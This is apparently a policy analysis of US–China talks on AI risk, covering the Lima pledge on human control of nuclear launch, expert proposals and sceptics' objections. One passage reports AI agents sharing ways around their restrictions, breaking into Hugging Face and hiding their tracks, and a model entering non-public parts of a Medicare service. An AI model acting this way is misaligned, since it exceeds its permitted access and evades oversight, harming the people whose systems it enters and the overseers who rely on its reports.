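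The dialogue is more likely to have mattered in Beijing. CISS does commissioned research for China's foreign ministry, among others, so its scholars were well placed to explain an American idea to officials who distrusted it. Their influence is plausible, but nobody has documented it. When a reporter in Lima asked why China's position had changed, Sullivan said he couldn't speak to China's decision-making. Officials had also discussed the subject without the scholars' help. At the Geneva talks in May 2024, both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent a computer-triggered nuclear war, according to The Japan Times (2024).

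Such joint work can easily fail to influence policy. In 2021 a Shanghai institute and the Carnegie Endowment published another joint study, on cyber threats to nuclear command, but Jiang says US–China policy reflected none of its points.

### Ranking the risks

Melanie Sisson of Brookings has proposed a way for the two governments to decide what to regulate first. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides a military crisis involving AI into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis can start with a technical failure, such as an error in a model or a distorted signal, or with a government's use of AI to disrupt or destroy something, whether deliberate or accidental. She then offers three ways to rank the causes:

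- by risk, meaning the probability of a crisis multiplied by its seriousness
- by volume, meaning the number of foreseeable scenarios that lead to one
- by time, meaning how soon the technology will be ready for military use

Governments can also rank by the severity of harm to civilians, either on its own or combined with these methods. Sisson sees no reason to expect one method to work better than the others.

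Where nuclear command ranks depends heavily on the choice of criterion. It comes first if topics are ranked by severity. If they are ranked by volume or time, it probably falls behind drones and surveillance software, since militaries already use these every day and there are many more ways for them to go wrong. The risk formula can't settle the ranking because, as Sisson says, there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities.

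In her reply, Xiao (2025) welcomes the ranking exercise as a starting point because it is academic and technical. Her larger worry is the security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. She advises the two governments to mark off areas too sensitive for cooperation and work together on less sensitive ones, such as safety principles. Nuclear command is presumably among the most sensitive, yet she also calls the Lima statement a "valuable precedent". These positions are compatible if the governments keep the nuclear item short.

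### What Chinese experts propose

Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, suggests in his essay for Xiao and colleagues persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima statement's principle, and perhaps extending it to other strategic weapons. Britain and France made a similar promise in 2022, so the main question is whether Russia would agree. He would also break nuclear weapons systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identify the risk at each one, and look for red lines that both countries could accept. He considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic, partly because AI may bring benefits there.

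Sun also advises against "rushing into substantive military dialogues". He wants the governments to reinforce principles they already share while doing more in civilian fields. So he supports starting with nuclear weapons, but not spending most of the effort on them.

Qi Haotian of Peking University argues in the same collection that militaries are building AI into many points of a large system of people and machines, so its role goes beyond "controlling the button". If he is right, repeating the Lima sentence would add little, and Sun's step-by-step analysis would be more useful. That analysis would also be much harder, because the systems are secret and keep changing.

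Jiang makes the most proposals. He wants the leaders to reaffirm human control and their officials to compare definitions of it in renewed talks on strategic stability. He proposes that neither country attack the other's AI systems in NC3, and that both keep nuclear weapons off unmanned platforms. He also suggests joint films about AI and nuclear war, and says China could raise the matter with Pakistan, and the United States with India. Some Chinese experts, he reports, think a no-first-use policy would simplify NC3 and relieve the time pressure on leaders. Their view links the American priority of NC3 to no first use, a much older Chinese priority.

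Other scholars put less emphasis on nuclear command. Cai Cuihong, also of Fudan, lists red lines in nuclear command alongside cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control and the protection of infrastructure, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina. None of these people speaks for the Chinese government. Several have worked together for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence of opinion in Beijing than their number suggests.

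### What each side would have to do

Jiang's ban on attacking AI in NC3 would require both countries not to hack those systems or tamper with their training data. In his reply to Sisson, Kahl suggests a similar pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's NC3. A human hacker who corrupted a Chinese warning model would break Jiang's rule but not necessarily Kahl's. Kahl's would forbid using an AI agent to jam an old radio link, which Jiang's might allow if the link used no AI. A ban on interfering with NC3 by any means would cover both acts.

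Such a pledge could be valuable, but neither government could verify it well. A defender may find an intruder without knowing who sent it or whether the aim was spying or sabotage, and finding no intruder is only weak evidence that there is none. The two sides would have to agree on which systems the pledge covers, and listing them would give each side a list of targets. Some of the satellites and communication links also serve conventional forces, so each military would be giving up targets it might want to attack in a conventional war. Jiang himself notes that the United States has long pursued ways to disable enemy missiles before launch, including cyberattack.

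The ban on nuclear-armed unmanned platforms would start with a promise not to deploy them in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. Jiang would later extend it worldwide and finally turn it into a treaty. Negotiators would first have to define "unmanned platform", since every ballistic missile is unmanned. Satellites and patrols might spot a large drone or an uncrewed surface ship, but they couldn't see whether it carried a nuclear warhead. Checking would require close-range inspection, which Jiang doesn't propose. An early ban may still be worthwhile, because a weapon is easier to give up before the navy or air force depends on it.

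Qi's suggestion for a crisis line is easier to test. When an AI system behaved strangely, each government would send a short standard message with the time, the sector affected, its confidence about who was responsible, any signs of faked signals, and the steps taken to contain the problem. The governments would first try to find out whether the anomaly was real and whether it was spreading, and could leave the question of blame for later. The receiving government would know at once whether a message had arrived and could compare it with its own sensor data, though it couldn't detect an incident that left no outside trace. The two governments could rehearse the exchange in peacetime. But the message would work equally well for a power grid, so the proposal doesn't require putting nuclear command first.

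Jiang admits that his measures fall far short of verifiable assurances. At the webinar, Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant in the track 2 dialogue, cited cyberspace as a warning, saying that governments spent years on norms nobody could verify and ended up accusing each other of breaking them.

### From an easy agreement to harder ones

Sullivan defended the Lima statement by saying that "you need to start somewhere" and build from basic principles. CNAS suggests that Trump reaffirm human control, that experts from both governments work out what it means in practice, and that the talks then move on to conventional weapons. Officials might discuss, for example, what should happen if one country's autonomous drone ship collides with a ship from the other. Stokes and Remler call military AI "the most tractable issue" because both countries want to avoid accidental escalation, whereas distrust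 over COVID-19 and Chinese surveillance hinders talks on the misuse of AI. They acknowledge China's poor record on a 2015 cybersecurity deal but argue that the United States can negotiate with confidence because it already has a policy on military AI.

Events since Lima have given this argument little support. The two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for well over a year afterwards, and the terms they published in 2026 left nuclear weapons out. But Biden left office two months after the statement, so this was not a fair test. The broader understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen does follow the order CNAS had recommended, though nothing public shows that the Lima sentence helped produce it.

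Past nuclear cooperation offers some support for early contact. The United States shared the technology of permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) finds that earlier engagement helped this succeed, and that a lack of it impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. This is a reason to start talks soon, but they could start with almost any topic.

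A more practical argument comes from the failure of the Geneva talks. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, called them "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) and blamed the mismatched agendas. Both governments have already approved wording on human control of nuclear weapons, so putting it first would let the delegations begin with something they can agree on. Hass himself, though, thought AI-enabled cyberattacks were the most pressing subject for the new talks.

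## Why do others want a broader agenda, or distrust the talks?

People reject the nuclear priority for two unrelated reasons. Some want the talks to deal mainly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because they think these models pose the worst new dangers. Others doubt that talking to Beijing about AI achieves much, whatever the subject.

### Dangers outside the nuclear promise

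Advocates of a broader agenda point out that Biden and Xi have already affirmed human control over the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and that neither country seemed about to give it up. Supporters of the nuclear priority mostly accept both points. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* presents it as good news that AI won't start a nuclear war "anytime soon". If so, more talks on the launch decision would mostly repeat a promise that neither country was planning to break.

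General-purpose AI, by contrast, has already caused trouble. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) describes two incidents involving OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In spring 2026 a swarm of them took over a disused German software wiki and posted about 18,000 times, sharing ways around their restrictions. Later, nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and covered their tracks. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training exercise. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

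Human control of nuclear weapons would have prevented none of this. But Khalid also points out that neither the wiki episode nor the Hugging Face breach involved a Chinese model, laboratory or engineer. He sees that as a reason for shared rules, but it could equally be a reason for Washington to regulate OpenAI, which it can do without consulting China. The case for talks is stronger when an accident crosses a border and looks like an attack, or when a criminal or terrorist group could use one country's model against both countries.

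China has its own reasons to worry about cyberattacks. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown flaws in software, and declined to release it publicly. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says Chinese officials first suspected hype or a pretext for shutting China out. She says they later feared that American firms would hold powerful hacking tools while Chinese telecom networks stayed exposed. Lee thinks this gave Beijing a real incentive to discuss misuse and crisis communication.

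NTI reports that American and Chinese experts met in Beijing in November 2025 and called for more cooperation to stop non-state groups from misusing biology.

A weakness of the argument for moving on from the nuclear principle because it is "already agreed" is that it applies to frontier AI too. A year before Lima, both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes as warning of misuse and "unintended issues of control" in frontier AI.

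### What the scientists have signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have produced the most detailed joint statements on frontier risks. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started these meetings in 2023 with two Western researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The participants have met five times:

- Oxford, 2023: they called for coordinated global action, and asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.
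- Beijing, 2024: they proposed red lines, including one against AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously and one against deceiving regulators.
- Venice, 2024: they discussed how to enforce the red lines and urged governments to prepare for emergencies, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).
- Shanghai, 2025: they took up misalignment, the problem of AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.
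- London, 2026: they asked states to cooperate against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse.

The London text is the most urgent. It warns that within a year groups with minimal technical skill will have some of a state's cyberattack capabilities, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The declaration also says biological risks are not far behind, and treats the cyber threat as a warning about later problems, including loss of control.

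These statements show that well-informed Chinese and Western scientists can agree on specific wording. They are weaker evidence that governments can agree, since the signatories commit only themselves and attend because they already worry about extreme risks. The statements also refer to nuclear weapons mainly as a precedent. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the Beijing meeting, says Cold War coordination helped avert "thermonuclear catastrophe" and calls for the same effort on AI.

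### Where the two countries' documents overlap

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in each country's domestic AI documents. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, draft laws and company white papers. They read each one line by line in its original language, tagged 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed, and graded each topic by how closely the two countries' passages agreed.

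| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | too little transparency for users; poor reliability | using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | failure in unusual conditions; bias; unexplainable results; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | testing models; simulated attacks; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
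| Weak | privacy | risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Nuclear command isn't in the table, but the method was very unlikely to include it, because the researchers left out international declarations and worked mostly with documents on civilian AI. The grades measure agreement rather than importance, and Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that common ground doesn't necessarily show where dialogue would be most valuable.

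The two countries can also differ greatly on a topic graded "moderate," such as dangerous capabilities. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information on hazardous chemicals, but classed that information as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Under Biden's executive order on AI, the question was how much more a model would help someone build a weapon than the internet would. A Chinese safety standard mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but a later draft dropped the reference. The American half of the comparison relies heavily on Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded.

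The study's first recommendation is that the governments discuss how to test models for capabilities that matter to national security, and how to keep those models away from non-state groups, although agreement on these capabilities was only moderate. Reliability, where agreement was strong, would go to technical standards bodies. This division of labour is sensible, but it is based on the researchers' judgement of what matters rather than their ranking.

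### A modest exchange, without chips

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes more limited talks than many advocates want. Technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks. They would cover cyberattacks, AI help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would trade concessions. The talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to restrict its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

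Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this kind of arrangement "parallel," meaning that each country does what it thinks wise and tells the other about it. MacCarthy and Schonander see the Lima statement as a model because neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. They say officials negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement, but this account is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's recollection of more than a year of negotiation over the sentence.

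Others want firmer results from the talks. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes for red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. McGuire, the former Biden official, wants agreements that would limit China's AI development and modestly limit America's. MacCarthy and Schonander think both aims must wait until the two governments trust each other more. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) keeps nuclear weapons on a broader agenda, suggesting that the leaders reaffirm the Lima principle and then discuss how AI errors could escalate a crisis.

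Technical exchange risks giving away dangerous or militarily useful knowledge, which a statement about nuclear launch does not. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain much of what a terrorist would want to know. A list of tricks that defeat a model's safeguards is useful to anyone who wants to defeat them, and techniques that make a model more reliable also make it more useful to an army. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, EconoTimes reports. For example, officials could share which dangers they test for and what result would make them hold back a model, but keep the test questions secret. That would protect the most dangerous details but make the exchange less useful.

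The two agendas also need different officials. Someone who can judge a cyber test probably knows little about missile warning, and the US Treasury, which leads the SI Dialogue, has no part in nuclear command. The two governments could therefore pursue both agendas at once, limited mainly by their leaders' attention. But unless China resumes the arms control consultations it suspended in 2024, the AI dialogue may be one of the few official settings where either side can raise nuclear command.

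### Can an unverified promise be worth anything?

In *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026), Andrew Harding of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, advises American officials to doubt that "non-enforceable or non-verifiable guardrails" on AI would meaningfully constrain Chinese behaviour. His paper covers AI only briefly and does not discuss nuclear command or oppose talks as such. Harding would judge the relationship by whether China keeps the promises it has already made, and he sees growing evidence that it doesn't. Its soybean purchases, for example, had been slow to pick up.

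His doubt about verification applies fully to the Lima statement. Satellites can count missile silos but can't show whether an officer or a program ranked the options on a commander's screen. Neither government is likely to let inspectors into a command bunker, because they could check only the software installed that day and might learn how to attack it.

China's past conduct gives sceptics more reasons for distrust. During a visit to Washington in September 2015, Xi said that China did not intend to militarise the islands it was building in the South China Sea. China later put missiles on them. The same visit produced the cybersecurity deal that CNAS concedes has a poor record.

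But China had something to gain by breaking those promises. It is harder to see what a state would gain by secretly letting a machine launch its missiles. The United States hasn't lowered its guard because of the Lima statement, so a cheat would have little to exploit. And a government that relied on automatic retaliation to deter an attack would want its enemies to know. The more likely breach is gradual, with officers relying on software more and more until their approval is a formality. Inspectors would struggle to detect that, and the government itself might not notice.

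Unverified promises very likely made the world safer at the end of the Cold War. In autumn 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. Thousands of warheads left ships and forward bases. Russia probably didn't carry out everything it had promised, and outsiders could never establish how much it left undone, so the case supports the sceptics too. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) argues that non-binding agreements, including Lima, can still reduce risk and build trust.

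Crisis channels depend even less on verification. Before the 1963 hotline, according to Lawfare, the Soviet ambassador in Washington had to give urgent messages to a telegraph runner and hope he didn't stop on the way. Leaders later used the hotline during the Six Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But a hotline helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

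Sceptics also object that China conceded nothing it valued at Lima. That is probably true, and the United States conceded nothing either. But Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?* argues that China's earlier refusal even to discuss a ban suggested it would use AI to launch nuclear weapons. If that refusal was evidence of bad intentions, Xi's affirmation at Lima must be at least weak evidence against them.

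### Does Beijing want talks or chips?

Some also suspect that Beijing wants dialogue mainly to win relief from American controls on advanced chips. Its delegation raised the controls in Geneva, and the suspicion is more reasonable because the Treasury now handles AI alongside trade. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), American officials had hoped for a dedicated round of AI talks before Xi's visit, not just a session within the September trade consultations, and for a joint working group with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate.

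China's behaviour doesn't quite fit the theory that its main aim is access to chips. When Washington opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, Beijing slowed the purchases because officials feared depending on American technology, Lee writes in the DigiChina forum. China may still want relief from other controls, such as those on chip-making equipment. Beijing also worries that safety talks could become another attempt to contain its technology. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a warning to that effect from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster.

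McGuire wants tighter chip controls and MacCarthy wants looser ones, but both would keep the subject out of the AI talks. This separation faced a small test in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, predicted that Washington would tighten chip controls and that the dialogue would survive. The Shenzhen summit went ahead the following week, with AI still on the agenda.

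### The growing arsenal

China has about 600 nuclear warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030, according to the estimates Peach cites. It refuses to discuss these numbers with the United States. A sceptic can fairly say that the Lima statement let Beijing look responsible while avoiding arms control and building more warheads.

This is a good reply to anyone who presents Lima as a substitute for arms control. It is a weaker argument against discussing AI, because China wasn't offering a deal on warheads for the United States to give up. The build-up also makes a mistaken launch more dangerous, especially if China adopts launch on warning. Peach reports that Chinese participants in a 2025 track 2 meeting said their country's existing arsenal was too small even for minimum deterrence. Many also worried about Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system. Chatham House proposes that each government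 explain which of the other's systems it fears and why. American officials could then learn more about the reasons for the build-up without first getting China to discuss numbers.

### Whom would the talks constrain?

The fear that talks would restrict only the United States is mostly about frontier AI. Human control of nuclear launch doesn't require either military to give up anything it wants, whereas a limit on training or releasing models could make a company lose its lead. American AI companies also face lawsuits, reporters and employees who speak out, so they would find it harder than Chinese companies to break a limit secretly. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown and warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Trump resisted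 new curbs that month because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported.

An exchange like the one MacCarthy and Schonander propose would avoid this problem because it would bind nobody, but for the same reason it couldn't stop a race. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials think talks would also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials would learn something too.

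Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, raised a different concern when he warned against a drift towards global governance. His office has avoided multilateral rules. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the senior adviser it sent to an international meeting on AI governance in 2026 spoke about adoption and economic growth. The drift he fears is possible, since MacCarthy and Schonander think their exchange could grow into a global institution, though not one that regulates. A bilateral understanding on nuclear launch carries less of that risk. The sceptics' arguments about costs and global governance therefore weaken the case for the broader agenda more than the case for the nuclear one.

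### Verdicts on the 2026 agreements

Analysts expected little from the September agreements. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Others saw room for modest steps.

The incident channel has drawn more specific criticism. EconoTimes noted in November that the two governments haven't defined "incident" or said who will staff the channel or what each side should do when it receives an alert. It also reported Christopher LaRoche's view, from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

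The governments agreed to discuss AI's risks and report incidents but left nuclear weapons out, which favours the broader agenda. But the subjects they found easy to agree on aren't necessarily the greatest dangers, and Bessent's account of Shenzhen brought military decisions back into the discussion. The published terms also lack details. For example, if OpenAI's model had entered a Chinese health database instead of an Australian one, they don't specify whether Washington should have sent an alert or how Beijing should have responded. A sceptic would have predicted such gaps, but they are normal for an agreement only two months old and don't yet show that the channel will fail. Much depends on whether officials settle these details before they need to use it.
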